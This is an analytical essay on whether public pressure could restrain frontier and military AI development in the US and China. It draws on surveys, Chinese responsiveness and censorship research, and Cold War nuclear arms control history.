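A broader campaign might have helped Anthropic if the public shared its objections. In January 2026, a month before Hegseth's ultimatum, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

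| AI's role | Without lethal force | With lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds supply routes in satellite images | Identifies targets for air strikes |
| Works with a human in control | Recommends evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Acts alone | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

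In every country people preferred the nonlethal uses, and the system that kills without human intervention came last. Even so, its average score fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive system, and the researchers expect more opposition to an offensive one. They did not ask about mass surveillance of a country's own citizens, the other use that Anthropic refused.

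The survey also suggests that not everyone who worries about AI opposes its military use. The researchers estimated how average support for the six uses varied with each of people's other attitudes, holding the rest constant. Support was 0.45 points higher for each additional point in people's rating of AI's benefits to society, and 0.17 points higher for each additional point of hawkishness. The researchers had expected worry about AI's risks to reduce support, but each additional point of worry went with 0.10 points *more* support. Perhaps worried people think their country cannot do without a dangerous technology if its rivals will have it. They may also just regard AI as important, for good and ill, and a single survey is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

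Moral objections to autonomous weapons barely affected overall support for the six uses, though they clearly reduced support for the system that kills on its own. A campaign against such weapons would therefore start with some sympathy, but one against military development of frontier AI in general would start with much less, even among people who want AI companies to slow down.

### Whether pressure could reach a secret AI project

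The historical cases and the Anthropic dispute differ in what people could see, what it cost them and who was able to refuse.

| Program | What the public could see | Cost close to home | Who could refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | The planned sites | Warheads near the suburbs | Congress | Moved |
| SHAMROCK | Nothing for 30 years | Loss of privacy, unknown to its victims | Congress and the telegraph companies | Stopped, with similar surveillance from 2001 |
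| Maven | Google's role, once it leaked | Little, outside Google | Google, for its own part | Continued with other suppliers |
| Military use of AI without Anthropic's limits | The dispute, but not the operations | Possible surveillance | Anthropic, for its own part | Continued with other suppliers |

The government changed its own conduct only where Congress could cut off funding or change the law. When a supplier refused, the department found another. Four well-known cases cannot show how often pressure works, and they exclude every program that stayed secret.

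A refusal would have more effect if all the capable suppliers refused. If four companies could do the work and each independently had a 0.5 probability of refusing, all four would refuse only one time in 16. Coordination among their employees would make a joint refusal more likely, and the brief from OpenAI and Google staff shows some willingness to support a competitor. The appeals ruling makes a joint refusal less likely. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that any company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

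The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how little harm to local people matters when the public doesn't know a project's purpose. In 1943 the US government evicted about 1,500 people from the Hanford site in Washington State without telling them why. Congress paid for the project, but very few members knew what the money was for. When Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of war spending, asked about Hanford, Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to stop, and he did.

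A secret frontier AI project would be harder to hide because it would need a great deal of computing power. Neighbors can see a large data center, and so can anyone with satellite images. Americans were already fighting data centers in 2026. But observers would see only the building, and the government could satisfy the neighbors by moving it, much as it moved the missiles in 1969. It could also build on federal land, where county zoning rules generally do not apply, or rent space in existing commercial data centers.

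Suppliers are a more promising route, since the government would probably need chips and researchers from a handful of companies. Some of those researchers would learn of the project early and could refuse to join it, but they could not lawfully tell the public why once they had clearances and classified information. Members of the intelligence committees would probably know too and could try to withhold the money. They would have no protests or polls about the project to cite, so a briefing from an expert they trust would probably influence them more than a rally about AI in general.

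Leaks could alert the public, but they might come late. The SHAMROCK surveillance program ran for 30 years before Congress exposed it, and the surveillance that President Bush authorized in 2001 ran for four years before the press revealed it. Frontier AI changes a lot in a year, so even an unusually quick leak might come after the agency had built the system campaigners wanted to prevent.

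## Whether public pressure can move the Chinese government

Chinese citizens cannot vote out the leaders who would have to accept a limit on frontier AI, but Chinese officials do sometimes give way to the public. Political scientists use the term "authoritarian responsiveness" for an unelected government's tendency to answer or concede to citizens' demands. There is good evidence that local officials respond to everyday grievances, but much less evidence that public pressure affects national strategy, which would include a decision to limit frontier AI.

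### Requests to 2,103 county governments

In an experiment described in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu posted requests for help on the web forums of Chinese county governments. In each request, a fictional man said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and that he was supporting a sick mother and a son at school. He said a neighborhood committee had told him he was not eligible for Dibao, China's minimum-income benefit, and he asked the county to help him get it.

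The researchers randomly assigned each county to one of four versions. The control version contained only the request. In another, the man added that people around him had the same problem and that they would try to "figure out what we can do together" if the county couldn't help. In a third, he said he would have to report the problem to higher officials, and in the last, he described himself as a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party. *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*, by Pan and Xu, gives the results for each version.

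| Added to the request | Any reply | Reply that anyone could read | Reply with detailed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 23.15% | 15.34% | 12.7% |
| Threat of collective action | 30.82% | 23.29% | 18.6% |
| Threat to complain to higher officials | 29.99% | 19.11% | 16.9% |
| Claim of Party loyalty | 26.46% | 18.52% | 13.0% |

The control group's reply rate of 23.15 percent and the original article's figure of about one-third are both correct, but they are shares of different totals. About 717 of China's 2,869 counties were due to get the control request, and 166 replies is 23.15 percent of 717. Many counties had no working forum, so the request went through in only 519, and 166 is 32 percent of 519. Among the 2,103 counties where any version of the request went through, the threat of collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points and the threat to complain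 to higher levels of government raised it by 8. The claim of loyalty raised it by 4, which could easily be chance.

So pressure from ordinary people had an effect, and Party membership had little or none. But the experiment measured only replies, and the researchers did not expect any county to do more than write back. The man was asking for Dibao, a benefit that national policy already provided, so officials could explain how to apply without changing any local or national policy.

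The reason the threats worked also makes the result hard to extend to China's top leaders. A complaint to higher officials frightens a county leader because those officials decide promotions. They also judge county leaders partly on whether protests break out, so the threat of collective action may have worked through the same fear. The top leaders have no superiors for citizens to complain to, so citizens can press them only through unrest or the prospect of it.

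### What the censors remove

Chinese censorship offers some evidence of how seriously the leadership takes that prospect. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could remove them, then checked which had disappeared. In the first half of 2011, censors removed about 13 percent of the posts.

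The researchers identified 87 bursts of posting and compared the share of posts that censors removed during each burst with the share they removed on the same topic at other times. When a burst concerned an event that might bring people together, such as a protest or the arrest of a known organizer, the share removed was 27 percentage points higher on average. When it concerned government policy, the share was 1 point lower. Censors were no more likely to remove a post for scathing criticism of leaders, and supporting the government did not protect a post about a protest. On a local website in Wenzhou, censors removed every post backing an environmental activist whom the central government itself supported, probably because he had a record of organizing people.

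Later work suggests that the censors tolerate less criticism than this implies. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts coincided with official consultations, in which the government had invited people to criticize its proposals. Shao, in *The Dilemma of Criticism*, found in a survey experiment that about 60 media professionals were inclined to tolerate complaints about the government's performance but to block challenges to the Party's leading role.

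Censors have also become faster since 2011, when they worked mostly by hand and often took up to a day. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping's interest in immortality, which never arrived. Automated systems now do the first scan and people make the harder judgments, although Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, thinks new slogans can still get past both for a while.

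A Chinese blogger can therefore probably write that AI is dangerous or that a ministry is regulating it badly. But if the blogger invited readers to gather outside an AI company, as PauseAI does in Western cities, censors would probably remove the invitation even if the leadership agreed with its message, because they look for such calls to gather.

### Air pollution

Air pollution is the strongest case of the Chinese public influencing national policy. The US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own readings of fine particles in 2008, when the city's official figures left them out. In 2011 the property developer Pan Shiyi and other celebrities used Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter, to call for official readings, and the city began publishing them in January 2012. A year later Beijing had some of its worst smog on record. The central government adopted a national plan with targets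 for particle levels in September 2013, and Premier Li Keqiang declared "war" on pollution the following March. The air in most large Chinese cities has since become much cleaner.

Smog also had other opponents, including health officials and leaders who wanted to move the economy away from heavy industry, so this history cannot show how much the public contributed. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) gives clearer evidence on enforcement. The experiment randomly assigned firms to receive either public or private complaints whenever they broke pollution standards. It covered nearly 25,000 major polluters, which produced more than three-quarters of China's industrial emissions. Public complaints to the regulator on Weibo reduced violations by more than 60 percent, while private ones did much less.

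Extra likes and shares on public complaints also made regulators 40 percent more likely to respond in writing and 65 percent more likely to investigate on site, according to *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary of the experiment by SCCEI, a Stanford research center. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that the public complaints shifted regulators' attention from helping the economy grow to avoiding unrest over pollution.

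The air pollution case is better evidence than the county forums because pollution actually fell. It also bears on the claim that China will never restrain a technology it considers strategic. The leadership has long treated economic growth as essential to its hold on power, yet it accepted some loss of growth for cleaner air.

But the people complaining on Weibo were asking regulators to enforce standards that the central government had already set. In effect, they were helping Beijing monitor compliance. They could do the same for a cap on frontier AI only after Beijing had adopted one. Even then, they would have trouble spotting violations, because a forbidden training run isn't visible to residents as smog is and looks like any other work in a data center.

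The government also limited public debate about pollution. In 2015 the journalist Chai Jing released *Under the Dome*, a documentary about smog that drew more than 100 million views within days. Censors took it down about a week after its release, although the leadership had already declared its war on pollution.

### The Covid protests of 2022

The end of China's zero-Covid policy is a more dramatic example, and harder to interpret. Zhou, Luceri and Ferrara (2023), in *Unveiling the Dynamics of Censorship, COVID-19 Regulations, and Protest*, trace the protests back to the Shanghai lockdown in spring 2022, which left people short of food and work. In October, a banner against lockdowns and dictatorship appeared on a Beijing bridge. Workers fled a locked-down Foxconn factory in November. On November 24, a fire killed ten people in a building in Urumqi, where the policy had confined residents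 to their homes. Two days later, crowds in several cities began holding up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors.

On December 7, eleven days after those gatherings began, the government dropped most of its Covid controls. The timing suggests the protests mattered, but the policy was already failing. The government had loosened some rules on November 11, before the fire. The Omicron variant was spreading faster than local officials could contain it, and mass testing had drained their budgets. I think the protests hastened a change that was coming anyway, perhaps by weeks or months.

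Even so, zero-Covid was closely identified with Xi himself, so a policy's importance to the top leadership does not make it permanent.

The zero-Covid protesters wanted the government to end lockdowns, which were expensive and hurt hundreds of millions of people at once. A campaign to limit frontier AI would ask it to give up something it expects to benefit from, in order to prevent a harm that most people have not felt. Mass layoffs or a serious accident could change that.

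A limit on AI would also have to last. Protesters can get a government to abandon a policy in a week, but an international agreement needs years of compliance, and somebody has to keep up the pressure throughout. After the blank-paper protests, police tracked down and detained some of the participants, and no organization survived to make further demands.

### Nationalist protest

Both of those cases concerned domestic policy. On foreign policy, the mass protests that the Chinese government has tolerated have mostly been nationalist. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that Chinese leaders use such protests as a diplomatic signal. Crowds can turn on the government and are hard to disperse once they have formed, so allowing them to gather shows foreign governments that China's leaders would face danger at home if they backed down. Leaders can also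 show that they want to settle by preventing protests.

Weiss compares two crises with the United States. In May 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the Chinese government let students throw stones at the US embassy in Beijing. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American spy plane, the government kept students off the streets and released the American crew after 11 days. People were angry both times, but the government decided whether they could show their anger in public.

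If nationalist feeling entered a negotiation over AI, it would probably make China less willing to compromise. The US has spent years restricting China's access to advanced chips, so many Chinese people could easily see a cap on AI as another attempt to hold their country back, especially if American companies were still ahead when it took effect. But the 2001 case suggests that leaders who wanted an agreement could keep nationalist opposition under control. Weiss's account therefore gives campaigners little reason to expect Chinese crowds either to demand a treaty or to prevent one.

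### Which complaints about AI get an answer

China has no equivalent of the American movement against data centers. Wang (2026), a human rights researcher, attributes the absence to "control, not consent" in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*. Wang points out that digital-rights groups, unions, environmentalists and parents' organizations in the United States each press a different objection to AI, often with help from journalists and lawyers. Since Xi came to power in 2012, the Chinese government has crushed independent organizations of this kind and imprisoned human rights lawyers. People can still complain individually, but they have almost no way to combine their complaints.

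Even individual critics take risks when they object to the state's use of AI. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticized facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and later warned about a national digital ID. Authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account. Censors have also removed articles asking the government to let in foreign AI tools, so censorship is not limited to people who fear AI.

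The government is more receptive to complaints about jobs, scams and harmful products. Wang mentions a court ruling that a company could not lawfully fire an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over the work, and restrictions on chatbots that foster emotional dependence. Official outlets also raise some of these worries. Stanciuc's *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections* (2026) reports that the official trade union newspaper warned in June that AI could displace 70 million jobs and urged regulators to protect workers. Individuals also talk openly about losing jobs to AI. The Star's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) names Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer whose boss had asked whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues.

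On October 23, 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be careful about how widely and how fast AI spreads through industries that employ many workers. In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, Farquharson (2026) considers it new for a body with that much authority to call so clearly for slower adoption. Public pressure may be part of the reason. But Chinese economists had also been warning that layoffs would weaken consumer spending, and the government could have acted on that warning even if it did not fear unrest.

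The guidelines concern the use of AI, not the development of more capable systems, and they also direct universities to expand AI programs "at an exceptional pace". Job losses are the most likely source of mass pressure over AI in China, and the government could relieve that pressure by keeping AI out of workplaces such as call centers, without limiting its companies' efforts to build the most powerful model in the world. People who worry about losing control of AI have no comparable grievance to organize around, and for now their concerns reach the leadership mainly through scientists and advisers.

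### What Chinese people tell pollsters

Surveys can also show what Chinese people want, since respondents don't have to organize or publish anything. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including 2,036 in China. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries and among the highest in China.

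The researchers then tested what kind of regulation people wanted. Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals, covering AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

- **Purpose:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen innovation.
- **Author:** government authorities, or technology firms.
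- **Level:** national, or international.

Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. Across all seven countries, respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They also preferred government and international rules, but much more weakly.

Chinese respondents preferred government rules to company rules, and national rules to international ones. They leaned toward safety, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese people had no preference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 7 out of 100 such surveys, and researchers usually require fewer than 5. The result is weak evidence of a slight preference for safety, and it does not prove that Chinese people are indifferent.

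The findings on whether rules should be national or international are more discouraging for an international agreement. China was the only country surveyed where people clearly preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. So international regulation was not the public's preference in either of the two countries whose consent matters most. However, the questions did not mention frontier AI or a treaty between the two countries, and people might feel differently about a deal that bound their main rival.

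Other surveys find that Chinese people are much more optimistic about AI than Americans are. Wang cites a 47-country survey by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. People can be optimistic about AI and also support regulating it. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, found this combination among 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, whom they questioned in April 2024. Many future officials study at these two universities, which are China's most prestigious.

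| Statement or question | Agree or support | Disagree or oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7.5% |
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 25.7% | 60.7% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% |

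More than a third of the students supported a pause, which is a sizable minority for an idea with no organized backers in China. In American polls from 2023, 51 to 61 percent of adults did. The students also ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Their answers are more than two years old, and AI has become far more capable since.

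The students' support for cooperation is compatible with the preference for national rules in the larger survey, because someone can think that China and the US need to work together and still want Beijing to write the rules that apply in China. A treaty in which each government enforces agreed limits on its own companies would fit both views better than one that creates a powerful international regulator.

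### How far to trust the answers

Chinese survey respondents may say what they think the government wants to hear. Preference falsification means publicly stating a view one does not hold, usually from fear. Researchers can estimate how common it is with a list experiment, which lets people express a view without revealing that they personally hold it.

In a list experiment, people in one group read three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in a second group do the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership." Suppose the first group agrees with 1.90 statements on average and the second with 2.57. The difference of 0.67 implies that about 67 percent agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody can tell which people do.

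Two online surveys of about 2,000 Chinese people each, in June and November 2020, used both direct questions and lists. The figures below for direct questions come from the June survey.

| View | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | just over 50% |
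| Would not protest, because of fear | 8% of those unwilling to protest | nearly 40% |

People overstated their support for the government by more than 25 percentage points on average. Even the list experiments may overstate support, because respondents who suspect the authorities are monitoring an online survey may not trust the method. Estimates vary. In *Support for government in China*, Hickel cites several other experiments that put trust in national leaders or the central government between 62 and 77 percent, but also an earlier one that found only a 4-point difference between direct and indirect answers.

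The questions in these experiments were about the Party and its leaders, a more dangerous subject than AI. If people overstated their optimism about AI by the same 25 points, the 69 percent in the KPMG survey would fall to 44 percent, still above the 35 percent in the United States. The actual overstatement is probably smaller, because someone can dislike a chatbot without opposing the Party.

But respondents can easily guess the approved answers to some AI questions. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), a video from the state news agency, promotes the 69 percent figure and suggests that useful products and stronger legal safeguards may explain it. The government says it wants AI regulated, and it guards its own authority over the rules. The Chinese answers in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey closely match those positions. Choosing between whole proposals gives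 respondents some cover, since they can pick one for any of its three features, but a nervous respondent could still choose whichever proposal looked politically safest each time. The students also had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid, which gave them another reason to be cautious.

Preference falsification also makes protest hard to predict. When people hide their views, each underestimates how many others agree, and an event that reveals the agreement can bring out a crowd that no one had predicted from polls. A serious AI accident might have that effect in China, but campaigners cannot count on it, and no one can say what the crowd would demand.

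### Pressure from abroad

Since Chinese citizens have so few ways to organize, foreign campaigners might try to pressure Beijing themselves. Two campaigns around the 2008 Beijing Olympics had very different results. In 2007 American activists began calling the Games the "Genocide Olympics", because China bought oil from Sudan and sold it weapons while Sudanese forces and allied militias were killing civilians in Darfur. Within months, China had appointed a special envoy and was pressing Sudan to admit UN peacekeepers. China had other reasons to want the conflict settled, including its oil investments, but it had done very little before the campaign threatened its Games.

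In the spring of 2008, demonstrators disrupted the Olympic torch relay in London, Paris and San Francisco over China's treatment of Tibet. Chinese crowds responded by protesting against the foreigners outside branches of the French supermarket chain Carrefour. Chinese officials met the Dalai Lama's envoys but conceded nothing.

China could change its policy on Darfur without giving up much, whereas it regards Tibet as a question of sovereignty. Frontier AI is more like Tibet, because the leadership connects it with national security and economic strength. The political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones argues in *Hostile Forces* (2022) that the Party sometimes publicizes foreign criticism of its human rights record, because people who see the criticism as a rival's attack tend to side with their government. The Party can use warnings about AI in the same way. In September 2026, after a week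 in which Silicon Valley figures talked about AI destroying humanity, China dismissed the alarm as "fearmongering", according to the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Its author, Catherine Thorbecke, thinks Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart.

Protests outside Chinese embassies would probably achieve little and could help officials portray AI safety as a foreign plot. Campaigners who press their own governments to accept the same limits they want for China are harder to dismiss as part of one, because Beijing would gain something from their success.

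Foreigners may do more good by supplying information. When the US embassy published its air quality readings, Chinese people used them to demand better data from their own government, though the embassy had not asked them to do anything. In June 2012, five months after Beijing started releasing its own data, a Chinese official told foreign embassies to stop publishing theirs. Independent tests of Chinese AI models could have a similar effect if they revealed dangers that Chinese users and regulators cared about, though censors would find the results easier to hide than smog.

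## The nuclear arms race: protest in the West, scientists in Moscow

The closest precedent for an AI treaty with China is nuclear arms control with the Soviet Union. Millions of people in the West campaigned against nuclear weapons. The Soviet government did not answer to voters and suppressed independent protest, yet it signed several treaties. Its leaders learned about arms control partly from their own scientists, some of whom had been meeting American colleagues for years. Historians still disagree about how much the campaigns and the scientists each contributed.

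### The test bans of 1958 and 1963

In the 1950s, atmospheric nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world. Strontium-90 settled on pasture, passed into milk and collected in children's bones. Parents could worry about this without knowing anything about nuclear strategy. In 1957, American campaigners founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). The same year, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village that gave its name to a long series of conferences.

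The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced a halt to testing in March 1958, and President Eisenhower agreed to join five months later. By the end of the year both countries had stopped. The halt lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union began testing again.

Talks on a permanent test ban stalled over underground tests. American opponents said the Soviets could make an explosion's seismic signal 300 times weaker by setting it off in a huge cavern. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) call that an exaggeration, but they also describe the Soviet government as paranoid about inspectors. In early 1963 the US wanted seven inspections a year and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning all tests except underground ones.

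In January 1960 the physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed a Pugwash meeting of scientists in Geneva to help with the technical disputes. Party documents cited in *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) record that the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences then had to ask the Communist Party's Central Committee about sending a delegation. The request reached a session of the committee's Secretariat the following month.

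Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, met Khrushchev in April 1963 and assured him that President Kennedy wanted a treaty. He then helped organize the public campaign for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout, and with it the public's main reason to protest. Both countries kept testing underground, and the US carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A campaign that depends on a harm people can feel may weaken once governments deal with that harm, even if the arms race continues.

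### The movements of the 1980s

In 1979 NATO decided to put 572 new American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. The Soviets were already deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach any Western European capital. Many Europeans feared that the superpowers would fight a nuclear war on their territory. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981. Two years later some 550,000 demonstrated in The Hague, when the Netherlands had 14 million people.

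Ronald Reagan became US president in 1981 and began a large nuclear build-up, while some of his officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. Their talk helped turn the small Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign into a mass movement. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, credits the idea of a freeze to Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher. Peace groups had been asking the US alone to stop making nuclear weapons. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying the weapons.

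The figures below come from Wittner's account and two others. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* draws on records in the Reagan Presidential Library. Wallis wrote *How Boycott and Divestment Campaigns Helped Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* as the head of a group campaigning for nuclear abolition.

| Test of support | Result for the freeze |
|---|---|
| 62 towns in western Massachusetts, November 1980 | Won in 59, including 30 of the 33 that Reagan carried |
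| Rally in New York, June 1982 | Nearly 1 million people |
| House of Representatives, August 1982 | Lost, 204 to 202 |
| Referendums in ten states, fall 1982 | Won in nine |
| House of Representatives, May 1983 | Won, 278 to 149 |
| Five national polls, 1983 | 72% in favor and 20% against, on average |
| Senate, October 1983 | Lost by 18 votes |

Support was lower where opponents campaigned against the freeze. About 60 percent of those who voted on it in November 1982 supported it. In California, where Reagan spoke against it and supporters spent about $2 million on advertising, it won by only 52 percent to 48. The comparison with polls is rough because different people answer polls and vote in referendums, but support at the end of a contested campaign was clearly below the 72 percent found in a poll.

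The House victory was also limited. According to Maar, the nonbinding resolution left the two governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. A week later, Congress authorized money for the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads. In 1984 the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, endorsed the freeze and lost 49 states. Wallis writes that the freeze campaign then lost most of its activists, and demonstrations shrank.

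### What the White House did about it

Reagan's staff took the Freeze campaign seriously from the start. In memos Maar found, National Security Adviser William Clark wrote in April 1982 that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge." Red Cavaney, another official, advised colleagues not to deride the campaign's supporters and warned that neutralizing the movement completely would be "exceedingly difficult." James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, thought the administration would have to adopt "freeze language" to win over any large part of it.

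Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, ran the counter-campaign. In an interview for Wittner's article in the Boston Review, he recalled ordering officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies to make at least four public appearances each within 30 days. In every city, they had to appear at a college, on a drive-time radio show, before a civic group and on another talk show. Reagan claimed in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped start the antinuclear campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

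Reagan began to sound more like the protesters. In April 1982, soon after senators introduced a freeze resolution, he started saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Terry Dolan, a conservative activist, complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration.

Officials who only wanted to defeat the Freeze campaign would have written much the same memos and speeches, so these records do not prove that the campaign changed policy.

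The pressure may have encouraged a new weapons program. In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. The physicist Edward Teller had written to him eight months earlier that such technology would be a "uniquely effective reply" to the freeze's supporters. Maar thinks SDI took away much of the movement's momentum by letting Reagan promise safety from nuclear weapons without a freeze. Teller's letter does not establish Reagan's motive, but if Reagan wanted to answer the movement, the protests helped create the program that later delayed arms control for years.

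### The case that protest changed policy

Wittner's evidence for a change in policy comes mainly from interviews with Reagan's officials and from their memoirs. Wittner sympathizes with the movement, and the officials were recalling events from several years earlier, but many of these officials had opposed the movement and had little reason to exaggerate its influence.

Congress had the most direct hold over the administration because it controlled the money. Reagan wanted 200 MX missiles but got 50, and senators demanded a serious commitment to arms control in return for even those. McFarlane said that getting the money required "an arms control policy worthy of the name."

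Allied governments also passed on to the US the pressure they felt at home. Shortly before the end of 1982, Secretary of State George Shultz warned Reagan that these governments could not hold out against opposition to the missiles unless the US made reasonable offers. By March 1983 Shultz had persuaded Reagan to propose equal numbers of missiles on each side. The Soviet government did not accept.

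In November 1981, the US made the offer that eventually became a treaty. Under this "zero option," it would cancel its new missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. Reagan later attributed the offer to "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe," and mentioned the demonstrations. Richard Burt, a State Department official, joked to a protest leader that the government had taken the idea from the movement's banners. The Soviet missiles were already in place and the American ones were not, so the offer looked like a bad deal for Moscow. Thomas Graham, an arms control official, said the administration made it to make sure the talks failed, though other officials denied this.

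The Soviets did refuse, and the US deployed its missiles. But in February 1987 a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to negotiate medium-range missiles separately from SDI. By then the US had spent years telling Europeans it wanted to eliminate those missiles, and Shultz thought that backing out would be "political dynamite." In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, admitted that she had supported the zero option in the hope that the Soviets would never accept it.

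If Wittner is right about why Reagan made the offer, protest affected the treaty even though the largest marches had ended four years earlier. A government that makes a proposal to calm its public may have to honor it later if the other side accepts.

### Rival explanations, tested by dates

Other explanations credit the American arms build-up, Soviet economic decline or Gorbachev himself. The order of events helps to separate them.

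| Year | Western protest and votes | US government | Soviet government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Mass marches in Europe | Proposes the zero option | Rejects it |
| 1982 | New York rally; referendums | Opens talks on long-range missiles | Keeps deploying SS-20s |
| 1983 | House backs a freeze, Senate refuses | Announces SDI; first missiles arrive in Europe | Leaves the talks |
| 1984 | Freeze loses at the polls with Mondale | Reagan makes a conciliatory speech | Stays out of the talks |
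| 1985 | Movement much smaller | Resumes talks; refuses to stop testing | Resumes talks; Gorbachev takes power and stops testing |
| 1986 | House votes to limit testing | Refuses to limit SDI at the Reykjavik summit | Insists on limits to SDI |
| 1987 | No revival of mass marches | Signs the INF Treaty | Drops the link to SDI and signs |

George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice president and successor, credited the build-up. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," he said in 1992. But until 1985 the build-up mostly had the opposite effect. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, responded to the new American missiles in Europe by breaking off talks, and the Soviet Union sped up its own deployments. His successor, Konstantin Chernenko, agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, although the American missiles were still there.

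The build-up also gave the US something to trade. If protesters had kept the American missiles out in 1983, the Soviet Union would have had much less reason to destroy its own. The marches may have delayed a deal, because Soviet leaders could hope that Western voters would stop the missiles without any Soviet concessions. That hope ended only when the West German parliament approved deployment in November 1983. So the protests could have helped get the zero option proposed but also made Moscow slower to accept it.

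Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) attribute the change in Soviet policy mainly to the Soviet economy, which could no longer support a worldwide rivalry with the US and its richer allies. Economic decline explains why a Soviet leader would want relief. It explains the timing less well, because growth had been slowing since the 1970s but policy changed sharply within months of Gorbachev's arrival in March 1985. A defender of the economic explanation could reply that the same decline led the Party to choose a younger reformer, in which case the economy and Gorbachev are parts of one explanation.

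Of the Soviet-side explanations, Gorbachev's arrival best fits the timing. But it cannot explain why the zero option already existed, or why Reagan called for a world without nuclear weapons in January 1984, 14 months before Gorbachev took office. According to Wittner, Shultz and Reagan had grown anxious about the failed talks and the European demonstrations. Reagan also personally disliked nuclear weapons and was about to run for re-election. His pollster, Richard Wirthlin, regarded the public's fear of nuclear war as "a huge vulnerability."

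Wallis raises the strongest objection to crediting the marches, that American nuclear policy did not change while they were at their height. The treaty came three years after the movement collapsed, under a president who could not run again. Wallis prefers to credit boycotts of weapons contractors, which were growing in the late 1980s, but concedes there is "no direct evidence" that they affected the industry. One of Wallis's examples, Ford's lawsuit over a California county's boycott, dates from March 1988, after Reagan had signed the treaty.

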